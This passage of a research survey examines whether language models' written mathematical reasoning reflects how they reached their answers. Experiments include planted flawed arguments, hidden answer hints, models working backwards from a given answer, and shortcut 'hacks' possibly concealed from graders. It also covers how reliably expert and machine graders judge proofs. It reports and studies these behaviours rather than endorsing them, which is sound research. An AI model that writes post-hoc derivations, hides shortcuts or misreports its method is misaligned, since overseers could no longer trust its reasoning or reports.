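Predicting the specific answer a wrong method would give avoids much of this difficulty. If the pupil answers 6 for the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 6, that points to the halving method, whereas an answer of 9 suggests only that something went wrong. Subtracting signed numbers is an even better test, because (−5) − (−8) is hardly any harder than (−8) − (−5).

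#### What a label of "spurious" can mean

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) is a competition to tell robust from spurious reasoning by examining a model's internal workings. The organisers take problems that a model always solves and rewrite them in up to seven ways. An answer counts as robust if no rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as spurious if any rewrite lowers it by at least 25.

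One of the entrants' reports, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on what these labels measure. In all 20 cases where two of its four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. The labels seem to depend mainly on the problem, since we would expect some disagreement if "spurious" meant that a particular model had used a bad method.

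One rewrite adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is to say there is no solution. Ishraq and colleagues estimate that this was the most common reason for a "spurious" label on olympiad problems, though they based this estimate on only seven suitable problems. They also tested a small model called Skywork on contradictory versions of other competition problems. It failed to point out the contradiction in all 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. A solver can miss an added contradiction and still have solved the original problem by a valid method.

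### Whether models have stable bugs

Separating problems work best when the solver uses the same rule consistently, which many of VanLehn's pupils did not do. Models could be more or less consistent than pupils.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency on tasks that are easy for people. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but their chance of getting all four questions in a family right, four times each, averaged 86%.

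Among the top twelve models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question. If a missing skill had caused the failures, a model that failed one question should usually have failed the other three as well. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a typical question correctly four times in a row. Its score for families would also have been about 93.8% if its failures had always affected whole families, and 77.4% if failures on different questions had been unrelated. Its actual score was 80.5%, closer to the figure for unrelated failures.

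This counts against broad misconceptions, but a narrow bug could produce the same result. If only one of four subtraction problems requires borrowing from a zero, a pupil who mishandles zeros would fail that one every time and get the other three right. Some of the results are consistent with a narrow bug. About half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

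The exam is less informative about mathematics in particular, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The best model scored 98.3% on the families that tested arithmetic and similar skills, which leaves few errors to examine. In 8% of wrong answers, the model made a more rule-like error by solving the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepting a false premise, instead of noticing the changed detail.

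Other studies have asked models the same question repeatedly. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors on trivia and science questions that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts. Within two families of models, the larger versions made fewer inconsistent errors, but their repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on passages in which a familiar word had a special meaning that the model had not seen. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 multiple-choice questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in ten further attempts. A majority vote among the ten left 62% of the original errors in place.

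The two studies differ on whether models share their errors. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Tan and colleagues found that a second model consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that the first model repeated. These results need not conflict, because Tan and colleagues used a much stricter test, and Wu and Xiao chose questions with a built-in trap.

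Repeating an error on one question is not enough to show that a model has a buggy procedure. A model that has learned a wrong date will give it every time, but that mistake doesn't help predict its answers about other dates. A buggy procedure has to predict errors on problems the model has not yet been given, as the one-column lookahead did. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) argues that many of models' mathematical errors are systematic in this way and compares them to pupils' use of valid strategies on problems where they don't apply. However, none of these studies compared a leading model's answers with those produced by a library of wrong rules, which would be the most direct way to find out. Chen and colleagues' programs would make this comparison fairly easy.

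### When the model gets the new problem right

Suppose a model solves (−8) − (−5) by writing "subtract the sizes, then write a minus", and then correctly gives 3 for (−5) − (−8). The second answer shows that the model can handle signed numbers, but it doesn't make the first trace valid or show how the model got the first answer. The model may have used the wrong rule on the first problem and a valid method on the second, as pupils do. It may also have remembered the answer −3, or worked it out correctly without writing down the method it used.

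The steps written with the second answer can narrow this down. If the model states the wrong rule again but still answers 3, the written rule can't have produced that answer, because it gives −3. Some unwritten calculation must have supplied or corrected the sign. If the model writes a valid derivation, the first trace remains unexplained.

A longer series of problems could also show whether a model writes down the wrong rule selectively. A solver who honestly follows the rule can't tell when it will fail, so they should write it down as often for (−5) − (−8) as for (−8) − (−5). If a model wrote the rule only on problems where it gives the right answer, it would have to be using something other than the rule to distinguish them. It might be working out the answer first and then choosing steps that lead to it. More innocently, it might be checking that the first number is further below zero,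 which makes the rule safe to use, and leaving that check out of the trace.

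## Experiments on whether the written steps produced the answer

A teacher who reads a correct simplification of 16/64 can't tell whether the pupil worked it out or copied the answer from a neighbour. She could test this by taking away the neighbour's paper, or by changing a line of the working and asking the pupil to continue from there. Researchers can run similar tests on a model. Changing the written steps should usually change the answer if it depended on them, and should often leave it the same if it came from somewhere else.

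Barez and colleagues apply this idea to single steps. If a researcher can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant. A researcher can also leave the steps alone and put an answer in the prompt. For the triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, they imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model that then answers 32 without mentioning the line took its answer from the prompt rather than from the addition it wrote.

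An experiment of this kind shows what the model does after something is changed, which isn't always what it did before the change. Similarly, a pupil who can recite 7 × 8 = 56 may still have found the answer in the test by adding up seven 8s.

### Asking for the answer alone

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues had their small model give only a final answer, without written steps. They collected its 64 leading candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers and extends them. The candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. They included it for 83% of the solutions with "miracle steps", which are unexplained jumps to a correct value, and for 63% of the other flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

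Yuan and colleagues think memory is a significant part of the explanation. A model that saw the problem and its answer in training could recall the answer and skip to it when its derivation failed. They judged three other explanations insufficient: that the problems were easy, that the answers were easy to guess, and that the model was estimating from cues in the question.

Blind guessing is the easiest explanation to rule out, because 64 random guesses among the AIME's thousand possible answers would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. It is harder to rule out that the problems were easy. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model solves fewer than 20% of competition problems in one attempt, but their data also include the easier MATH set. Estimation is harder still to rule out. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 1012, 675, 1350 and 808. The search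 returns 64 candidates however confident the model is, so finding 809 among them doesn't show that the model had more than an estimate.

The gap between 83% and 63% may also be smaller than it looks. If the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps in the researchers' catalogue, its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 94%. The comparison is also only with other flawed solutions. Sound solutions would be the natural baseline, because a model can probably guess the answers to many problems that it also solves properly. If the figure for sound solutions were also 83%, a correct guess would not be evidence of where the jumps came from.

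### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues let models write out their steps but told them not to use "hacks", the shortcuts that avoid the skill a problem is meant to test. They wrote four versions of the instruction, one of which listed the forbidden shortcuts. Another, "necessity", required the solution to show that no other answer was possible. A third, "guardrail", explained the grading rule but allowed legitimate searches. The strictest, "pre-commit", required the model to state its plan first and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four allowed the model to abstain if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

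GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 336 hard problems under every version, and the panel of machine graders judged their solutions.

| Instruction | Right answers | Right and not hacked | Hacks among all solutions | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
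| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers, forbidding hacks should have produced more right answers reached honestly. The models mostly abstained instead, which is some evidence that the written shortcuts were supplying those answers. If a model had worked out a sound derivation but written it up as a guess, it could have written the derivation when asked.

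The strictest instruction also lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, of which 3.4 points were right answers that the panel did not consider hacked. Nearly all of that 3.4-point loss came from Claude, whose unhacked right answers fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Gemini's fell by 0.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 1.1. Some abstentions must therefore have been on problems that the model could have solved.

On contest mathematics, by contrast, unhacked right answers rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity instruction, so the models could apparently derive some answers that they would otherwise have guessed.

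The main weakness is that an instruction controls what a model writes, and the panel sees only the writing. A model could still guess the answer and then write a derivation for it. Ren and colleagues let models abstain partly to discourage this. But their panel misses many hacks even when models haven't been told to avoid them, so some of the fall from 22.3% to 6.9% may be due to better concealment.

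### Planting a flawed argument

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, each leading to a particular wrong answer, for 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and four other areas. The researchers compared each result with the tested model's ordinary solution, leaving out cases where the model already agreed with the planted argument.

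To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion throughout, unless it explicitly identified what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. The planted argument also had to change the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer. For example, if a model normally answers 12 and the planted argument leads to 15, the model would not count as faithful if its reasoning concluded 15 but it answered 12 without identifying an error in that reasoning.

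| What the model does next | Consistent? | Changed by the argument? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the argument and answers 15 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Continues the argument to 15, then answers 12 | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Works out 12 without mentioning the argument | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the error, works out 12 and answers 12 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

Twelve open models failed this test 49.7% of the time, with failure rates of 72% in mathematics, 76% in code and 30% in legal questions. Most failures were unexplained changes of conclusion, like those in the second and third rows, and fewer were due to a lack of influence. Han and colleagues suggest that the failure rate is high in mathematics because models must correct a local error to reach the right answer, and they often do so without saying so.

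The last row of the table shows a problem with the definition. A model that points out the planted error and returns to its original answer has done the right thing, but it counts as unfaithful because its answer hasn't changed. Models are probably better at spotting errors in arithmetic than in legal argument, so some of the gap between subjects may reflect that skill rather than faithfulness.

The same doubt applies to a comparison of training methods. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and format, which may have taught the models to disregard their written steps or to recover better from bad ones.

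A model may also treat a planted argument differently from steps it would have written itself, and its response to the argument doesn't show how it reached its original answer. When the researchers tried a version of the test on closed models, whose reasoning they couldn't edit directly, the models often treated the planted text as a message from the user.

### Training a model to ignore its own step

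With a commercial model, nobody knows which method the training encouraged. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* avoids this problem by training tiny models from scratch on two million lines of arithmetic. Each line has a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, for example

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round after 96, and 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. A model can learn to calculate the answer from the written step or from the original problem. To find out which, the researchers replace the 18 in the written step with a random number, such as 50. A model that uses the step should then answer 31, while one that ignores it should still answer 96.

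The models could fit error-free training data perfectly by calculating the answer from either the written step or the problem, but they learned to use the step. The paper attributes this to simplicity, since calculating from the step takes only a subtraction, while calculating from the problem also takes a multiplication. When the researchers made the problems longer, the models kept using the step under conditions where they had stopped using it on shorter problems.

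Those conditions were errors in the training data. The researchers replaced the first number of some intermediate steps at random but left the final answers correct, which made the steps less reliable. The models kept using the intermediate step until the error rate passed a certain level, above which they increasingly ignored it but still wrote it down. With errors in 10% of steps and 1% of problems, a single model used the step early in training and ignored it by the end. Between those two stages, when the step and the problem implied different answers, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers.

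Right answers after wrong steps, the sign a marker would look for, also became much more common once the error rate passed the threshold. In this small setting, that sign appeared along with the causal one. But when a model that doesn't use its written step happens to get the step right, its solution looks exactly like that of a model that used it.

Another experiment in the paper is harder to interpret. The researchers used problems of the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, modulo 38, and treated 0, 2 and 19 as values of c that often let a model answer 0 without the intermediate step. The answer is always 0 when c = 0 and is 0 half the time when c = 19, but it is 0 only once in 19 times when c = 2. The paper's text and figure caption also contradict each other on whether changing the step mattered less on these problems.

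Even a clear result would have been ambiguous, because an unchanged answer is evidence of a shortcut only if changing the written step should have changed the answer. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so a model that uses the step faithfully gives the same answer after the change. Averaged over the three values of c, a perfectly faithful model would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 8% across all problems.

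### Valid steps from a different calculation

Researchers can sometimes trace the calculation inside a trained model. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The study used attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another and the output. Some features acted like entries in a lookup table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", and others did addition more directly. An estimate can be enough if something else supplies the last digit. The sum must end in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, and 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 36 + 60.

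When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is valid and gives 95, so error analysis would reveal no mistake in the account.

But the model described its method after answering, when asked about it. People can also be wrong about how they did a sum. The example shows that the model's account of itself was unreliable, but not that it ignores steps written before an answer. Barez and colleagues describe traces that leave out such shortcuts as "lossy, not false", because the written reasoning may still have contributed to the answer.

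Researchers can test reasoning written before the answer by hiding a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, also described by Barez and colleagues, the hint was an answer, which models usually adopted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have cautioned that counting acknowledgements can overstate unfaithfulness, and a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used its written steps to reach the answer.

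Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tried to measure the hidden influence itself. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve a problem, then gave it the same problem with its earlier answer attached. This time they told the model that an expert considered the answer correct, and that it could use this information but must not mention it.

They then had another model identify which earlier steps each later step needed. For the perimeter of the triangle, the final addition needs the line that gives the hypotenuse as 13, but not the line that introduces Pythagoras' theorem. Liu and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when they removed the steps that weren't needed (D₁), and how much they changed again when they removed the needed ones too (D₂). The unfaithfulness score is the first change as a share of the total:

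D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If removing the unneeded steps changed the prediction by 0.2 and removing the rest changed it by another 3.8, the score would be 0.2/4, or 5%.

With the hidden answer in the prompt, the average score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2. The score for the whole trace hardly changed, going from 17.7% to 17.2% on MATH and from 19.7% to 19.6% on Omni-MATH-2. When the researchers supplied an outline of the solution instead, the whole-trace score rose to 18.9% on MATH. The measure therefore seems to distinguish a hidden answer from hidden guidance about the steps.

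The hint was the model's own earlier answer, so the model could have written the same derivation as before, whether or not it was sound. The score doesn't measure whether the steps are valid, so it can rise when someone marking the work would see no change, and it can't show how many of the derivations were sound. The scores were also not consistently related to whether the final answer was right.

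The measure divides up the model's dependence on earlier text, but an answer remembered from training might depend on hardly any of that text. Both D₁ and D₂ would then be close to zero, and their ratio would mean little.

### When the answer comes first

The effect of starting from an answer is often easier to see when the model can't derive that answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Claude Sonnet 4 had to write the working of a twelve- or thirteen-year-old who had reached a particular wrong answer. It was told to pick one plausible mistake, commit to it from the first sentence and never change course. In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the pupil had answered 4.

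The model wrote x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. It then added that since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package held 10 − 6 = 4. Nothing in the problem justifies the 6, which is the difference between the model's answer and the one it had to reach. In another trace, the model worked out 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18, wrote that this was not right, and replaced it with "12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36", although that expression also equals 18.

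A machine grader gave 23.8% of the 26,584 traces the lowest score for realism. That score covers both traces that solve the problem and then force the result and traces that are incoherent for other reasons, so the share of forced results is unknown. The grader also missed some forced results. In one trace that passed the filters, the model calculates that a driver must average 90 miles per hour, then answers 60 because the driver "already drove at 60 mph".

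The researchers used another check that is better at detecting forced answers. They removed the end of each trace and had a model trained to continue pupils' mistakes finish it. If the steps lead to the wrong answer, the continuation should reach that answer too. It did so for only 42.9% of traces, although 67.3% had received the top score for realism. A forced answer usually fails this check because the line that forces it comes at the end and is removed. A continuation can also fail because the second model made its own mistake.

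These traces show what working backwards can look like, but not how often models do it unprompted, because the model was given the answer to reach. That answer was wrong, so at least one step had to be wrong too. When the supplied answer is right, a capable model can often write a valid derivation that shows no sign that the model worked backwards.

Researchers can use a model's internals to tell whether it reasoned towards its answer or backwards from it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given to a model with the false hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, with a cosine of 0.8 and a result of 4. Lindsey and colleagues analysed the model's internals and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because 4/5 = 0.8.

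### Loose writing or another source

When a written step is invalid, the model may still have reached its answer by a sound calculation and written it up badly, as mathematicians do when they copy a sign wrongly on the board and carry on with the right one. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace needn't include every internal calculation to be faithful. If bad writing is the explanation, the model that wrote 16 for the hypotenuse and then used 13 only wrote down the wrong number.

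Follow-up questions can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model reached its answer by a sound calculation despite writing a bad line, it should usually be able to write the calculation correctly when asked, and to solve the problem with new side lengths. A model that had only remembered a perimeter of 30 might fail at both. Success wouldn't prove that the model had calculated the original answer, though, because it could be working out the derivation for the first time.

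A researcher could also edit the trace by changing the later 13 to 14 and letting the model finish. An answer of 31 would show that the final addition used the written number. An answer of 30 would be ambiguous, since the model might have already known the perimeter or corrected the hypotenuse again. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to look for the value 13 inside the model, alter it there, and see whether the answer changed. A sound but unwritten calculation should use that value, but a model that remembered the perimeter would not need it.

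The existing experiments suggest that each explanation is sometimes right. Ren and colleagues' models derived more answers to contest problems when instructed, which fits the idea that models can often do better than they write. Their abstentions on harder problems fit it less well. Mere carelessness also does not easily explain the results from Yuan and colleagues' small model. None of its right answers to the 32 problems later set for stronger models came with a sound solution, although it may have been right only once or twice on some of them. If it had a sound method for these problems, at least a few of its successful attempts should have shown it.

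## How far human graders agree

A machine grader's score depends partly on how much the people it is compared with agree with each other. Ren and colleagues' panel of models agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.45. That is poor if two experts would agree with each other at 0.9, but about as good as could be expected if they would also reach only 0.45.

### What mathematicians accept as a proof

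Mathematicians can disagree about whether a short argument is a valid proof. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to think aloud as they judged short arguments in number theory. Weber presented four of them as students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. One of these attempts was essentially that n² = 3x, so n × n = 3x, so 3 divides n. Five mathematicians called it invalid, two called it valid, and one could not decide.

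All eight mathematicians had noticed the same gap. The last step works because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the argument never mentions this. With 4 in place of 3, the same steps would lead to a false conclusion, since 4 divides 6² but not 6. They disagreed about whether students on an introductory proof course could take the theorem about primes for granted. One assumed that the course hadn't covered it, because the exercise would otherwise have been silly. If graders disagree about which facts a proof can assume, they will also disagree about which steps are invalid.

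Weber's transcripts also suggest how experts might miss errors. The mathematicians read 225 statements whose validity they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. They hesitated over the other 77 before finding a reason to accept them, but gave a full derivation for only 15 of those. They relied on an informal argument for 33 and on examples for 19. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a, after checking only a = 2. That claim is true, but checking only a = 2 would not reveal the error in the claim that the remainder on division by 16 is always 10. The remainder is 10 when a = 2 but 2 when a = 4.

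In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave twelve mathematicians six proofs, five of them from Weber's study. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes but disagreed about the others, and split six to six on one that used exponentials and logarithms. One mathematician thought this proof probably worked, but objected that it didn't make clear how either function was defined, so she couldn't tell which of their properties it could use.

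Inglis and Alcock suggest that, apart from complaints about style, such splits may arise because some mathematicians overlooked problems that others spotted, or because they all saw the same problems but applied different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, investigated this by asking 109 mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most kept their original verdict.

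If the mathematicians who accepted the argument had overlooked the problem, hearing about it should have changed their minds. Some may have been reluctant to back down, but a difference in standards would also explain why applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, so a confident rejection does not mean other experts would agree.

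Agreement is much higher on ordinary textbook proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples. Sixty-two percent accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a purely visual one. The level of agreement a study finds can therefore vary widely, depending on how many borderline arguments it includes.

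Graders' judgments also depend on who they think wrote the proof. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. One explained that a strange step is usually nonsense if it comes from a student but deserves a closer look if it comes from a colleague. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* tested this in interviews with nine mathematicians and found that their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the stated author. Experts could reasonably disagree about which standard to apply to a language model, which is neither a student nor a colleague.

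### Giving marks instead of verdicts

Markers can disagree more widely when they give a score. In 1913, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott reported that 116 teachers had given the same geometry paper scores from below 30 to above 90 out of 100.

Scores for proofs combine several judgements. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four mathematicians mark six undergraduate proofs out of 10 and describe what they valued in a well-written proof. In a second interview, they evaluated three of the proofs again after reading marks on them. The second evaluation can help distinguish oversights from differences in standards, because a marker who had missed an error can correct the score, while one who had seen it and thought it minor has no new reason to. Four markers are too few to show how common either kind of disagreement is.

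Rubrics reduce disagreement between markers but don't eliminate it. In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies. In most of the estimates they collected, two markers gave exactly the same score 55% to 75% of the time. Rubrics worked better when they were specific to the task and scored each criterion separately, and when markers had sample answers or training. Sample answers probably help because it is hard to know what a phrase like "adequate justification" means without seeing some answers that qualify and some that don't.

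### Experts marking models' proofs

The clearest evidence on how far graders agree about models' work comes from *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a set of research-level problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems also graded the solutions, scoring each from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution) and answering eight yes-or-no questions about it. To test reliability, several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the problems, which produced 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

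| Question about the solution | Graders agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it show understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Does it cite invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Is its logic incorrect? | 66.7% |

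Graders agreed most on the result and least on the logic, which is the judgement most needed for finding invalid steps. The gap is too large for chance agreement to explain. If two graders answer "incorrect logic" at the same rate, they will agree by chance at least half the time, so kappa can be at most (0.667 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.33, compared with 0.87 for the end result. These percentages also leave out comparisons in which either grader answered "not sure", which probably makes agreement look better than it was. With only 18 problems, the order of the last few rows could easily change.

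Graders can usually check a result by comparing it with a known answer, but to check the logic they have to look for a fault that could be anywhere. Schmitt and colleagues report that models often make just one unjustified assumption or false claim and confidently present it as a "well-known result". A grader who accepts it may find nothing else wrong.

Some of the disagreement about logic may only be about how to label errors. Graders kept their own notes on how to classify mistakes, and one sample note counts matrix errors as "calculation" and errors of theory as "logic". Two graders could find the same faulty matrix step but label it differently, so they would disagree on two rows of the table while agreeing that the solution was flawed. Schmitt and colleagues don't report how often graders agreed that a solution contained any error, which would better show how reliably they find invalid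 steps.

Graders gave the same overall score in 56.2% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40, and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. In the other 10% or so, they differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, as when one grader saw a complete solution and another saw minor progress.

Graders agree more often when the decision is simpler. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs marked by people. Two graders agreed on pass or fail about 90% of the time. But two graders can fail the same proof for different reasons, one of which may be mistaken, so agreement on the verdict doesn't establish that they would point to the same invalid step.

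### First Proof's referees

In June 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, had thirty specialists referee AI models' solutions to unpublished research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and that two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

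The referees often found that solutions covered the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that didn't contain the result. Experts are most likely to disagree about gaps like these, because one specialist may know the standard argument and fill it in without noticing, while another may suspect that there isn't one.

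In an interview for *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". The referees met for two days to do work that takes half a year or more for a typical proof.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the revision was minor and the solution passed. This test is much more concrete than asking whether a gap is serious, but some solutions were still borderline. Howlett therefore gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's as four or five.

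Researchers who use these verdicts to test machine graders must decide how to handle disputed cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one system's solutions and, from the rest, kept only those that the referees unanimously rated either flawless or in need of major revisions. This gives reliable labels but removes solutions near the pass mark, so a machine's score on the remaining ones may overstate how well it would do in ordinary marking. *RMA* (2026) assigned at least three experts to each problem from First Proof's first batch and reported any split verdict as inconclusive.

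### Which disagreements can be repaired

When one grader makes a mistake, another can often correct it. Schmitt and colleagues found that in some cases the second grader had marked a solution as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. Looking up the theorem would settle that disagreement. A disagreement over an overlooked error is also easy to settle once someone points to the line and gives a counterexample. A rubric helps less with these disagreements, though it can list the steps graders should read most carefully.

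Errors that both graders miss are harder to deal with because they look like agreement. If each grader misses 20% of flawed solutions and their misses are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. If the same flaws are hard for everyone to see, as many as 20% could get past both, and adding more graders with similar training wouldn't help much.

Graders need a written policy on gaps in solutions because they may apply different standards. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives two such policies. Under its olympiad policy, omitting a needed, nontrivial argument is a substantial error, even if the strategy is clear and the answer is right. Under its policy for research problems, the same omission is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. If a solution says that its main lemma follows by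 induction but leaves out a difficult, correct induction step, it fails under the first policy and passes under the second, even if two graders agree completely about what is missing.

Adding a second grader can reveal such a disagreement but can't resolve it, and a majority vote only shows which standard is more common on the panel. A panel of applied mathematicians might have passed the calculus argument that a panel of pure mathematicians failed. An adjudicator can settle one case, but the dispute will recur with the next solution unless the adjudicator also states a rule. Even then, graders have to decide what counts as "nontrivial". Greiffenhagen, who studied refereeing at mathematics journals, found that referees can also disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps.

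A rubric is most useful when graders agree on an error but deduct different numbers of marks, because it can fix the deduction in advance. The size of the deduction is still partly arbitrary, and changing it changes the scores. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), First Proof used a scale from −1 to 1 for its third batch, in October 2026, and counted 0.5 or more as correct. A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining results from the two batches, because both the problems and the rubric had changed.

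Researchers looking for invalid steps can avoid much of the disagreement over how to weight errors by not asking graders for a total score. If graders instead record the line and the fault, such as "line 7 divides by x without excluding zero", researchers can measure agreement about the fault separately from agreement about its seriousness.

### The ceiling for a machine grader

Human disagreement limits how well even a perfect machine grader could score. Suppose every solution is either flawed or sound, and each expert independently judges it correctly with probability r. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

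a = r² + (1 − r)²

If r is at least one half, this gives

r = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A machine that was always right would agree with one expert at rate r. The table applies this to the figures above. Its last column requires no assumption about who is right, because if three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree.

| Judgement | Two experts agree | Perfect grader matches one expert | Perfect grader matches majority of three | Three experts not unanimous |
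| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End result correct | 93.7% | 97% | over 99% | 9% |
| Proof passes | about 90% | 95% | 99% | 15% |
| Logic incorrect | 66.7% | 79% | 88% | 50% |

Under this model, a machine that matched a single expert's verdict on the logic 79% of the time might be making no mistakes. Labels that are right at least 95% of the time would require a majority vote of seven experts on each solution. If three experts had to agree unanimously, half of all solutions would be inconclusive.

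The ceiling is only approximate because experts' mistakes aren't independent. When experts make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and a perfect grader would match them less often than one would estimate from the table. If their standards differ, a machine could exceed 79% by learning one expert's habits, but it would then do worse against an expert with different habits. A high score against a single expert may therefore partly reflect imitation.

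Graders should also agree more about some faults than about others. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study reliably rejected proofs with clear mistakes, and most of the disputes about standards were over what an argument had left out. Experts would probably agree about a miracle step, such as the jump from x = −827 to 73, but less about a missing lemma. The 66.7% figure from *IMProofBench* covers both kinds of fault, so it may understate agreement about false statements and overstate agreement about gaps.

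## Machine grades compared with expert grades

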